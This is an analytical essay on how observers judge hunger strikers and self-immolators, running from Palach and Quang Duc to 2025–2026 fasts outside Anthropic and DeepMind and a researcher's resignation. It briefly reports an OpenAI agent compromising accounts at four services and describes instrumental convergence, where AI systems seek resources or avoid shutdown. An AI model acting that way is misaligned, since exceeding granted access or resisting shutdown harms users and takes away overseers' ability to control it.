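The missing cases would matter less if journalists missed them at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people go on hunger strike and 300 of them win something. If newspapers report 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, a researcher will find 240 successes and 70 failures, and the success rate will look like 77 per cent instead of 30. Newspapers can also over-report deaths, because a death is news, so Scanlan's figure of 6 per cent may well be too high for hunger strikers in general.

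Historians and activists then select again from the cases that newspapers reported. Fassbender (2020), in *Variations in the Effectiveness of Politically Motivated Suicide*, complains that researchers have relied on famous deaths without asking why others had no effect. He compares two men who died by self-immolation in protest at the Soviet-led occupation of Czechoslovakia. Ryszard Siwiec, a Pole, died in September 1968 after protesting at a crowded harvest festival, and few people heard his name for months. Jan Palach, a Czech student, died in January 1969, and his death inspired mass protest. Both men gave up the same thing for the same cause, so the size of the sacrifice can't explain the difference. Fassbender attributes it to the symbolism of each death and to whether an organised group could use it.

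People who know only the famous cases easily overestimate what self-immolation achieves. Wilkins claims in *The ultimate sacrifice* that it rarely fails to trigger some kind of response, but Biggs searched systematically and found nearly the opposite.

A hunger strike can also go largely unnoticed in a country with a free press. In late 2025, British prisoners awaiting trial over Palestine Action protests refused food. *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes* (Cammaerts, 2025) describes this as the largest hunger strike in Britain since 1981. Cammaerts found 12 mentions of it in the main British newspapers between 20 October and 10 December, and none in The Times, The Sun, the Daily Express or the Financial Times. He calls this a deliberate editorial choice, though a count of articles can't show why editors passed over the story. With so little coverage,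 most newspaper readers had little chance to see the prisoners as either martyrs or fanatics.

### Concessions without belief

Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, from an activist handbook, describes the tactic as forcing the authorities to either let the striker die or release them. Officials can make that choice without forming a view on the striker's cause. Scanlan similarly says in The Nation's *Starving for Justice* that hunger strikes work because no target of a protest wants to be responsible for a death.

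In April 1920 Sir John French, who represented the British crown in Ireland, gave in to a mass hunger strike at Mountjoy prison in Dublin. Officials freed 90 prisoners in three days, including 31 convicts released through bungling. Century Ireland describes French as a hard-liner who buckled. Anyone classifying hunger strikes by outcome would count Mountjoy as a clear success, but there is no sign that the strikers persuaded French of anything.

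Sometimes it is not even clear that the strike won the concession. In *Political Self-Sacrifice*, Fierke describes how members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other prisoners in Belfast fasted in 1972 to be treated as prisoners of war. After 37 days, before anyone had died, the British government granted them a special status with privileges such as wearing their own clothes. But the government was also negotiating a ceasefire with the IRA, and may have made the concession for that reason.

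Observers can also admire a hunger striker without agreeing or giving way. According to Cammaerts, the suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst recalled that even journalists who condemned her movement's policy admired its courage. They accepted that the suffragettes were sincere but still doubted their judgement. The British government found a way to avoid both deaths and concessions. According to *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, the "Cat and Mouse" Act of 1913 allowed it to release starving prisoners and rearrest them once they recovered.

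### Four deaths and campaigns that observers read differently

In Saigon in 1963, Thich Quang Duc, an elderly Buddhist monk, died by self-immolation to protest religious persecution by South Vietnam's Catholic-dominated government. The Buddhist movement had invited American journalists, and a photograph of his death went around the world. Within five months, after nine such protests, a coup instigated by the United States overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem. Biggs warns that the causes were complicated. Diem had begun to disobey American orders, and American officials thought his repression of Buddhists was distracting him from the war against communism.

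The protests after the coup are more informative than the coup itself. The Buddhist movement turned against the war, and the United States became hostile to the movement. Biggs counted 13 self-immolations in a single wave that began in May 1966, more than in the whole campaign against Diem. These protesters came from the same movement and tradition, and as a group they sacrificed more, but American officials no longer shared their goals.

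Repetition may also have played a part. Ross (2014), reviewing *Political Self-Sacrifice*, asks whether people develop something like compassion fatigue when protesters use self-sacrifice repeatedly. If they do, later hunger strikers for any cause will get less attention and sympathy than the first, even if they suffer more.

**Northern Ireland, 1981.** In 1976, the British government stopped granting special status to newly convicted prisoners. IRA prisoners responded by refusing to wear prison uniform and later went on hunger strike, first in late 1980 and again from March 1981. Ten men died in the second strike, including Bobby Sands, who had won a seat in the British Parliament while fasting.

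Fierke treats the strikes as a contest over what to call the strikers and their deaths. Margaret Thatcher's government insisted that the strikers were ordinary criminals, while they saw themselves as political prisoners. The Catholic bishops of Northern Ireland called the hunger strike a form of suicide, and other opponents called it IRA propaganda. Supporters took the prisoners' willingness to die as proof that they were selfless and that their cause was just.

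The words "suicide" and "martyrdom" imply different explanations for a death. Fierke argues that calling a death suicide takes the politics out of it and places the person outside the community, whereas a martyr suffers on the community's behalf. People who choose the word "suicide" look for causes in the individual's state of mind, much as Papastamou's participants did when he asked them to work out an author's personality. In 1981 both sides knew how long the hunger strikers had gone without food, but they disagreed about what the fasting meant, and fasting longer could not settle that disagreement.

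The Chinese government banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. In January 2001, five people whom Biggs identifies as followers carried out a self-immolation protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. State television broadcast film of it a week later, including images of an injured 12-year-old girl, and the authorities presented the protest as the work of a suicidal cult. An unnamed official told the Washington Post that most Chinese people had thought the crackdown on Falun Gong stupid until the broadcasts changed their minds. The government greatly increased its repression and within six months had effectively eliminated the movement inside China.

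This is the clearest historical case of an extreme sacrifice turning the public against a cause, but it is weak evidence that the sacrifice itself was too large. Viewers saw a child suffer, so they may have been reacting to the harm done to others. The government controlled the pictures and commentary, whereas American newspapers had circulated freely in South Vietnam. Falun Gong's leaders abroad denied any connection with the protesters, which left nobody inside the movement to defend them. The evidence about public opinion is also poor, because the official worked for the government that benefited from the change, and people in China had good reason not to defend a banned group openly.

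In 2024, Aaron Bushnell, a 25-year-old member of the United States Air Force, died by self-immolation outside the Israeli embassy in Washington while wearing his uniform. He called it an extreme act of protest against the genocide of the Palestinian people. An analysis in The Conversation argues that a uniform means different things to different people, and that those who think a protester has desecrated it may question the protester's sanity. More generally, it argues that protesters have limited control over how others interpret them, however carefully they plan, and that an audience's response may also depend on the protester's race, gender or age.

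### Explaining a protest as mental illness

Observers who attribute a protester's death to a psychiatric disorder have no reason to ask what the protester knew. Biggs thinks this explanation is usually wrong. He read protesters' statements and survivors' comments, and found only a few cases that suggested psychiatric disorder. But a person who wants the public to listen has good reason to write a calm and reasonable statement, and Biggs was not making clinical assessments. His evidence shows that most of these people could give intelligible political reasons. It doesn't rule out that some were also ill, though a person can be both ill and sincere.

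Professionals find such judgements hard even when they can meet the person. *Psychiatry and Hunger Strikes* (Wei and Brendel, 2010) discusses how psychiatrists assess whether a hunger striker in detention has the capacity to make decisions. It lists several limits on these assessments, including poor access to information and the influence of the profession's own values about death and suicide. People who have only read a news story are in a much worse position to diagnose anyone. Even a sound assessment would not show whether the striker is right about the danger or injustice that prompted the fast, because a person can be capable of deciding to fast and still be mistaken.

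### Conditions for a sympathetic reading

The cases suggest several conditions that make observers more likely to see the person as a martyr instead of a fanatic. These conditions are hypotheses, because the cases are few and all famous, and several of the conditions often occurred together.

Sacrifice seems to persuade far more people when the oppressor is visible. According to Biggs, self-immolation has its strongest effect when people admire the protester's courage and blame the opponent for the death. South Vietnamese Buddhists could point to a government that was persecuting them. When observers can't see who has wronged the protester, they are more likely to regard the suffering as self-inflicted.

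It also helps if the audience already has a tradition for making sense of the act. The legal scholar Richard Falk stresses the cultural authority of the monks who died in Vietnam, and the Irish prisoners could draw on an old custom of fasting against a wrongdoer. Biggs finds that self-immolation is less common in countries with a Christian or Muslim heritage, but this doesn't show how others respond to it. A tradition is not enough by itself either. Quang Duc drew on Chinese Buddhist texts, yet the Chinese government easily presented the Tiananmen protesters as members of a cult.

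An article in The Atlantic, quoted by Ohio University, argued that hunger strikes work best when there is an obvious solution. The 2013 Guantánamo strike lacked one, because the United States would not admit the detainees and feared what they might do if it sent them home. President Obama responded with a speech calling the opening of the camp a mistake and repeating his intention to close it, but UC Davis' *The 2013 Guantánamo Bay Hunger Strike* found no sign that he had done so. A demand can also be hard to grant even when it is easy to carry out. The British government could easily have let Irish prisoners wear their own clothes, but both sides understood this as an admission that the men were not ordinary criminals. A demand that an AI company end recursive self-improvement would have both problems, since agreeing would disrupt the company's work and concede that the work was dangerous.

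Protesters also need people who already agree with them. Scanlan notes that hunger strikes are most effective when third parties join in, and that some strikers have too few sympathisers for that. When Saddam Hussein refused food for 19 days in captivity in 2006, both Americans and Iraqis mocked him. This reliance on existing supporters makes the historical record less useful as evidence about credibility. If the people who call someone a martyr are mostly those who already shared the cause, the sacrifice may have moved them to act without changing anyone's beliefs. Biggs describes one of the main aims of self-immolation as getting sympathisers to join a protest, not changing their beliefs.

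Observers are probably more forgiving when the protester has no other way to be heard. Alberro (2022), in *Climate Change*, cites research suggesting that people have more sympathy for radical tactics when they see conventional politics failing. Similarly, Olivola and Shafir found that painful fundraising loses its appeal when there is an easy alternative. Prisoners are more likely to lack alternatives than free people, who can publish articles, give interviews and lobby politicians. But *Hunger strikes, media and politics* (2016) argues that a hunger strike requires public opinion, at home or abroad, that can be turned against the state, and a society that takes the threat of a death seriously.

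### Falling short of a promise

Some hunger strikers have lost credibility by giving up less than they had promised. In the early 1960s two Sikh leaders in India, Sant Fateh Singh and Master Tara Singh, each vowed to fast until death but stopped. Biggs notes that people blamed Tara Singh for stopping and that this discredited him. Cindy Sheehan, who fasted against the Iraq War in 2006, drew mockery after blogging about a coffee with ice cream in it.

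If a striker announces a fast to the death and then stops, onlookers may doubt that the promise was ever sincere. This risk is separate from the risk of looking like a fanatic. A striker who promises at the outset to stop on medical advice can end the fast without breaking their word.

### Asking for a hearing

Most of the conditions above affect whether onlookers feel sympathy or place blame, but do little to show that a protester's factual claims are correct. Even a sincere protester can say things that aren't true. Palach warned in his final message that he was the first of a group of volunteers who would also die, but according to Biggs the group was a fiction.

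The climate activist Angus Rose ended a 37-day hunger strike in London in April 2022 when a parliamentary group agreed to host a briefing on climate change for MPs and ministers by the government's chief scientific adviser. Politicians could grant this narrow demand without admitting that they had done anything wrong. More importantly, Rose's fast only had to convince them that the subject was worth their time, because anyone who attended could assess the adviser's evidence without trusting Rose.

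The concession doesn't show that the strike changed any politician's beliefs, and the group of MPs may have agreed to the briefing mainly to get Rose to eat. Rose could also be confident that the government's own scientist would confirm the danger, an advantage many warners lack. When experts disagree about a danger, the expert who gives the briefing may contradict the hunger striker. A striker who asks for a briefing anyway risks being contradicted in public, which a zealot would have less reason to do.

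## The hunger strikes outside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Guido Reichstadter, like Angus Rose, began by asking to be heard. On the first day of his fast outside Anthropic, he left a letter with the lobby's security guard asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet with him about the dangers of AI. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would keep fasting until Amodei agreed.

He also wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Amodei could have granted the meeting or given the explanation in an afternoon. Stopping his own company's work would have meant giving up most of its business, and he couldn't have stopped the global race alone.

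Reichstadter gave up after 30 days without a meeting, so he fell short of what he had said he would do. But he had not vowed to die, so his case is much milder than Tara Singh's.

His language probably gave onlookers more reason to doubt his judgement. At the start he called on Anthropic to end its "reckless actions". *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that when he stopped, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" that corrupt and inept governments were protecting. Many people could accept that a company is being reckless without accepting that there is a conspiracy. Thirty days of public fasting may have hardened his views, but he also had an ordinary reason to be angry, since the company had ignored him for a month.

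Reichstadter had fasted before, going without food for two weeks in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He told Morgan that he had first worried about powerful AI as a college student, and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear more concrete. He came to San Francisco in 2024.

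Someone who knows this history can explain the fast by Reichstadter's tendency to make sacrifices for causes, without considering AI. In the worked example, an observer who puts the chance that a striker is a zealot at 1 in 2, instead of 1 in 50, learns almost nothing from a long fast. But the history doesn't prove that he ignores evidence. Climate scientists broadly agree that climate change is dangerous, and a man who acts on well-supported warnings might reasonably act on several. His record makes his sincerity nearly certain but does little to settle whether he is right about AI.

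He fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall.

### Google DeepMind, September 2025

Michaël Trazzi began his fast in London on 5 September 2025, four days after Reichstadter. He was 29, came from Saint-Cloud in France, and had been an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, according to *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He had since become a filmmaker.

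Dazed reported that Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on the third day. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* instead reported that Sheremet, 25, started the strike on 5 September and Trazzi joined briefly. Dazed is more reliable here because its reporter interviewed Trazzi outside the office on the fourth day of his strike.

Reports also differ on how long Trazzi fasted, but he announced in a post on 11 September that his hunger strike was over, so it lasted about a week. Sheremet, who had planned to stay for one to three weeks, fasted for 16 days.

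Trazzi's demand was narrower than Reichstadter's. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier AI models, the most capable ones, if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same (statement reposted in Remmelt, 2025, *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*). Hassabis could have made that promise on his own, and DeepMind would have had to stop only if its major rivals all agreed too.

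Some AI safety advocates thought the demand was pointless because the other companies were very unlikely to agree unless governments forced them to, so DeepMind would never have had to keep its promise. Others thought the demand was clever because it asked little of Hassabis, yet his public promise would have been a large victory for campaigners and an awkward precedent for his competitors. The second view seems stronger if the aim was credibility. A striker who asks for something that a reasonable opponent could grant looks more reasonable, and a promise from Hassabis would have shown the public that the head of a leading company could accept a halt in principle.

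Trazzi ended his hunger strike without getting the promise from Hassabis. Morgan writes that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the strikes, although DeepMind did give a statement to The Verge.

### Three strikers, one set of reasons

Three people were on hunger strike at once, but their judgements that the danger was serious were not independent. Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter, and Sheremet came to join Trazzi.

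Their public statements also share whole phrases. Each man says that "we are in an emergency" and that experts have warned of a danger to our lives and those of our loved ones. The shared wording presented the three as a united campaign, and Wouters found that unity can help a group of demonstrators. But as evidence, the three fasts should count for little more than one, since all three men were relying on the same experts.

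None of them appears to have left a leading AI company. Trazzi came closest to being an insider, but he had done his research at a university, and he too was responding to public statements by companies and scientists. An onlooker could therefore learn almost nothing from these men's fasts about what the companies' confidential tests had found.

The strikers seem to have understood that they needed other people's authority. Sheremet cited Nobel Prize winners and pointed out that Hassabis had signed the statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that Amodei acknowledged the danger his company was creating. This was a sensible way to argue, because someone who doubts a hunger striker's judgement can still accept Hassabis's or Amodei's. Neither executive had an obvious reason to invent a risk that might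 bring regulation, though some people suspect that frightening talk is meant to make a product sound powerful.

However, the signatories and the strikers disagreed about what to do. Amodei and Reichstadter both thought the danger was real, but Amodei went on building AI and Reichstadter thought Amodei should stop. The strikers could cite Amodei's signature as support for their claim that AI was dangerous, but not for their claim that companies should stop building it. Going without food is also no evidence that halting would be better than carrying on carefully.

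### Anthropic, November 2026

Elliot Callender began his fast on 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. News reports differ on the day count. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware reported that he was on day three, while Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, reported day five. Callender's post for Thanksgiving, 26 November, gives day four, which matches Davis's count and a start on 23 November. He was still fasting on 2 December, when Pho reported day ten.

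Callender had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

The eight conditions for ending his strike, which TechSpot set out, are unusually varied:

| Condition that would end the fast | Who could bring it about |
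|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty halting further AI research, development and training | National governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the US | The governor or the president |
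| Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition | Callender |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Any researcher |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| Callender's health deteriorates past thresholds he has set | Nobody in particular |

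Only the first four are demands. The other four would end the fast even if no demand were met, and they make Callender look less like a zealot than a list of demands alone would. He had decided in advance how ill he was prepared to get. He had also allowed for stopping if he found a better use of his time, which someone who valued suffering for its own sake would be unlikely to do.

The condition about a new framework is the most interesting for judging Callender's openness to evidence, because it would let an intellectual discovery end the strike. But it is vague, and he would presumably decide whether a framework was credible. A clearer condition would have specified a result that would convince him the danger was small.

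The warning label is by far the easiest of the four demands to meet. Callender wanted it to include an explanation of why AI systems with very different goals might all benefit from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. He also wanted it to include how long researchers had been discussing human extinction, and a mention of an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts at four services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

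Anthropic had already warned investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that AI could kill everyone. Callender was in effect asking the company to tell its customers the same thing. Someone can find this request reasonable without trusting Callender's judgement, just as MPs could attend a climate briefing without trusting Rose. But the demand has an obvious commercial drawback for Anthropic, and a company might argue that a legal disclosure to investors serves a different purpose from a label on every product.

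Davis reports that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Prominent accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, then published a statement accusing the company of being disingenuous about safety. Unlike Anthropic, Callender knew only what the public did, but he had no shares to sell, so his fast could add a warning that was harder to dismiss as insincere. Someone who took both warnings seriously would have some reason to think the danger real. But the fast doesn't show that Anthropic was sincere, because Callender could be honest about his own fear and mistaken about the company's motives.

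### How journalists described the strikers

Four articles give a limited view of how the press treated the strikes: The San Francisco Standard's report from September 2025, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* from March 2026, and the reports by Davis and Tom's Hardware from November 2026. The first is from a local news outlet and the rest are from technology sites, so they are little evidence of how television or national newspapers covered the strikes.

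None of the four calls a striker a doomer, a fanatic or a zealot. The Standard describes "three men with deep concerns" and calls the fast an extreme form of protest. Futurism calls Reichstadter's strike "daring". Tom's Hardware is the most flippant. It calls Callender "gung-ho" about his chances and jokes about the chief executives he hoped to persuade, but it makes fun of his optimism, not his sanity. Davis's phrase "someone going by the name Elliot Callender" sounds wary, but it may only mean that he had not confirmed the name.

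The writers were more sceptical about whether the tactic would work. Futurism correctly says that Reichstadter's strike failed to pause the development of Claude, but it judges the 30-day fast by its largest demand and doesn't mention the meeting he would have settled for. Tom's Hardware expects Callender to struggle to change executives' minds. Readers who conclude that a striker has chosen a hopeless method may think less of his judgement in general, and ambitious demands make that conclusion easier to reach.

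The four articles vary a lot in how much of the argument they explain. Tom's Hardware gives four of its seven paragraphs to the dispute over recursive self-improvement, including the objection that other laboratories or countries would carry on if one stopped, and the difficulty of checking whether anyone was breaking a treaty. The Standard reports that Reichstadter's last meal was chicken and pasta, but it quotes experts' warnings instead of explaining how AI might cause extinction. Davis reports that Callender wanted a warning label but omits the main reason he thought one necessary. His article describes instrumental convergence as the idea that AI can achieve its goals in unanticipated ways, which leaves out the central claim that systems with different goals may seek the same dangerous means.

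The articles also differ in how much they say about Reichstadter's past. The Standard mentions his climate fast in one sentence, and Morgan adds the bridge and the protest over abortion rights, while Davis introduces him only as "a person named Guido Reichstadter". Morgan's readers therefore have far more evidence than Davis's that he is a habitual protester. Morgan's profile is not hostile, though, and its description of him as calm and almost frail invites sympathy.

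The Standard also reported that Reichstadter told Sheremet the biblical story of Sodom, in which Abraham bargains with God to spare the city if it contains ten righteous people. He added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." The reporters quote him without comment. Some readers may see a patient man hoping to find allies inside the company, while others may notice that he has compared its office building to a city that God destroyed.

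Outside these four articles, the coverage was again fairly mild. Joe Wilkins's Futurism article *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence, "polarizing" and presented Sam Altman and Reichstadter as holding opposite views of it. TechSpot called worries about recursive self-improvement understandable and two of Callender's conditions for stopping, including the one about his health, "pretty sensible". That is slight evidence that a striker looks more reasonable when he sets limits on his own suffering.

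Two outlets gave nearly opposite accounts of a remark by Callender about bad press, which shows how easily a striker's meaning can change in reporting. Tom's Hardware quotes the remark under a headline saying that he "threatens" to fast for more than 40 days. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), says that he did not want to fast for more than 40 days because he hoped to spare the company bad publicity. InternetUA was repeating another site's report, so the quotation in Tom's Hardware is better evidence of what he said. But readers of Tom's Hardware would think he was putting pressure on the company, while readers of InternetUA would think he was being considerate towards it.

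The mild coverage doesn't show that readers found the strikers credible. Journalists who think a protest is absurd may not write about it, and those who do may avoid insulting someone who is visibly suffering. Readers can also reach conclusions that a journalist wouldn't print.

### The dispute among AI safety advocates

People who already feared AI were in some ways harsher about the strikes than the journalists were. They argued about them in online forums in September 2025, while Reichstadter was still fasting, and much of the disagreement was about whether showing seriousness had any value.

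The critics' main argument was that a hunger strike shows the public that somebody is very frightened of AI, when the public mostly needed to hear that many scientists think AI could kill everyone, and why they think so. Nobody can work out those reasons from seeing a man refuse food. Critics added that frightened people with bad arguments also attract attention. In their view, AI safety advocates differ from cranks because their arguments survive scrutiny and their predictions come true, so they should present those arguments and predictions to the public.

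The critics were right that a fast mostly helps to show sincerity rather than good judgement. But they may have underestimated how many people doubt the sincerity of AI warnings. Company executives say that AI could cause extinction and then build it, so an onlooker can reasonably suspect that nobody really believes the claim. Reichstadter addressed that suspicion directly when he ended his statement with "Let us act as if this emergency is real". A fast also doesn't prevent anyone from explaining the science. The strikers gave interviews and carried signs, although the Standard's article suggests that reporters may cover the fast and leave out the explanation.

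A second criticism treated the strike as a threat. If a striker isn't willing to die, the company can wait for him to stop. If he is, he would probably have done more good by staying alive and working on the problem. Either way, critics thought, the company should ignore him. This argument works quite well against a strike meant to force a concession, but it is much weaker against one meant to inform the public, because a week without food is unpleasant enough to show that someone is serious even when everybody knows he will eat again.

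These two aims call for different kinds of fast. A hunger striker who wants to force a company to act has reason to set no end date and let the danger grow, and Reichstadter's indefinite fast fits this aim. Seeming both sincere and sensible is easier for a striker who announces limits, sees a doctor and stops when the doctor says so. Sheremet's planned one to three weeks and Callender's health thresholds fit this second aim better. Trazzi told critics that he was looking after his health and that medics nearby were willing to help, and he then stopped on medical advice.

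Critics also worried about imitation. Trazzi had partly justified his strike by saying it might encourage others, and Sheremet did join him. Some advocates thought this made things worse, because it put another person at risk without making either of them more likely to succeed. They wanted the community to assume by default that people who decide to risk their lives have made a mistake in their reasoning. One defender replied that risking one's own life is very different from risking other people's, and that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would justify the risk. The defender had a point about consent, but still needed evidence that a hunger strike reduces that chance at all.

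One forum user said he had no good way to tell a legitimate hunger strike from "delusional self-harm" and that Reichstadter's felt more like the latter. He asked the moderators to step in so that the post about it would not encourage others. This looks like psychologization, and it happened on a forum where many readers take AI risk seriously. It is only one comment, and concern for a stranger's welfare is a decent reason to make it. But it supports the suspicion that a severe sacrifice can lead even people who aren't hostile to the cause to talk about the striker's state of mind.

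Other advocates thought the critics were far too confident. One had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and put the chance that they work at about 90 per cent, but said he was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they were so different. Another agreed that the strikes would not shut down the companies, but considered them a useful first step because they would prepare people to expect large sacrifices over AI. Neither claimed to know that the strikes had changed any outsider's mind.

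Some people also thought Anthropic was an odd company to single out, because it presents itself as unusually careful about safety. Trazzi argued that this reputation was why the strike might work there. Staff who cared about safety would argue about the hunger striker outside, and Amodei, who had spoken publicly about the risks, would look inconsistent if he ignored the strike. The argument makes sense for employees, but a passer-by who has heard only that Anthropic is the cautious company may wonder why the protester hasn't gone to a more reckless one.

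Both Trazzi and Callender said that people inside the companies were sympathetic. In January 2026, Trazzi wrote in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. According to InternetUA, Callender claimed that several Anthropic employees had responded favourably to his appeals. These are the strikers' own accounts, and employees may be kind to a hungry person at the entrance without agreeing with him. Critics in 2025 noted that some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI. If the support came from them, the strike had reached people who already shared its concerns rather than persuading new ones.

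During the strike, Trazzi told a sceptic, Mikhail Samin, that he was fairly confident it would prove to have done more good than harm, and offered to discuss it again later in the year. He followed up in a January post, presenting a 22-minute documentary about the strike as his answer and mentioning coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. Returning to the question counts in his favour, since a zealot would have little interest in checking. But he was assessing his own sacrifice, and his evidence was about attention and sympathy. It would be much harder for him to find out whether anyone who had dismissed the warning now believed it.

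### Urgency and willingness to act

By December 2026 the journalist Pho had described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Critics of the strikes had worried that extreme acts would make the movement look unhinged. Pho's observation suggests that moderate behaviour can hurt its credibility too, because people who say that everyone may die and then carry on as usual can look as if they don't mean it.

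Callender's fast is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that other people who warn about AI risk do. It may also make their ordinary routines more noticeable.

People who expect a hunger strike to achieve nothing can decline to join one without being insincere, and onlookers can partly check their sincerity by looking at what they do instead. Someone who has left a well-paid job to work on AI safety has a much better defence against the charge of insincerity than someone who has changed nothing.

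The strikers later tried a form of protest that required less sacrifice from each person. In March 2026, nearly 200 people, including former technology workers and researchers, marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Futurism reported. Their demands included that Amodei publicly commit to pausing AI development. Trazzi was one of the organisers, and Reichstadter took part.

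## Researchers who resigned, compared with the hunger strikers

Jacob Coxon drew far more attention by leaving his job than any of the marches or fasts did. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, and by the following evening the post had more than 115 million views. Any of several differences between him and the hunger strikers could explain the response. One is that he suffered far less physically, which would fit the idea that a moderate sacrifice persuades better than a severe one.

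### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Coxon won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and tried commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He entered through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI and later specialised in pretraining. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns about safety. A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining work because it might be dangerous for the world, but Coxon carried on. He said he had assumed governments would slow development if they needed to.

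This history makes Coxon's warning harder to predict than a campaigner's, and the lawyer experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken suggests that people trust an unexpected message more. A sceptic can still find signs that he was predisposed to give such a warning. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, at school, and he later mixed with London's rationalists, a community that prizes rigorous reasoning. But he then spent about three years helping to build the technology.

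Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before resigning, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried at length in Turkish, he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase their fears carefully for the press and speak more openly in private. He said many people at OpenAI kept building AI because they had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

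Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues feared, and some of them backed him up. The Free Press Journal reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent unless governments regulated more strongly or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent. These replies are good evidence that some of the people building AI fear it, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified. The gap between the two figures suggests that even insiders have no agreed way of estimating the risk.

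Company leaders disagreed about the warning too. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang had a commercial reason to doubt Coxon's judgement, since AI companies buy Nvidia's chips, but doubting it was consistent with crediting his sincerity.

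Some AI enthusiasts did not even accept that Coxon was sincere. Hindustan Times reports that they saw his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements. An honest resignation could have attracted the same help as a planned one, so the amplification is poor evidence for the plot.

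### When people learned about the shares

Press reports soon treated Coxon's lost shares as a reason to take him seriously, but most of the early attention came before the public knew about them. The version of the thread that Yeniçağ published doesn't mention shares. Mills broke the news of the lost shares late on 9 September, in an article that already cited 115 million views. Hubinger had replied by that morning.

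The first readers therefore knew that Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic, but most could not have known that he had also given up equity. Learning about the equity may have persuaded people who read about him later, but it can't be why the warning spread so fast at first.

Coxon's financial loss may be weaker evidence of his sincerity than its size suggests. He said the financial cost barely figured in his decision, so an observer who believes him should infer less from the loss than if he had agonised over it. The loss turned out to be large. According to Boursorama (2026), most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

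### "Blood money"

On 9 November Coxon spoke at Stanford University with the political scientist Robert Reich, who asked him whether keeping his OpenAI shares made his warnings about AI less credible. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground, but said he liked money. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, he suggested that Reich could stop asking, then admitted this was a dodge.

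People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations he did not name, according to an AFP interview that The Standard published as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

His finances had not changed since September. Mills had reported in her first article that he still held equity in OpenAI, and NDTV repeated this the next day in a story that praised him for giving up money. Two months later, he was mocked for still holding that equity.

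Coxon's first sacrifice may have raised the standard for his next choice, so that once people knew he had given up shares, they noticed the ones he kept. Mills did not ask whether the researchers who had left Google had given their shares away. In Johnson's experiments, a donor already known to be generous gained little admiration from another gift. If Coxon's experience is typical, such a person can still lose a lot of admiration by refusing to give more.

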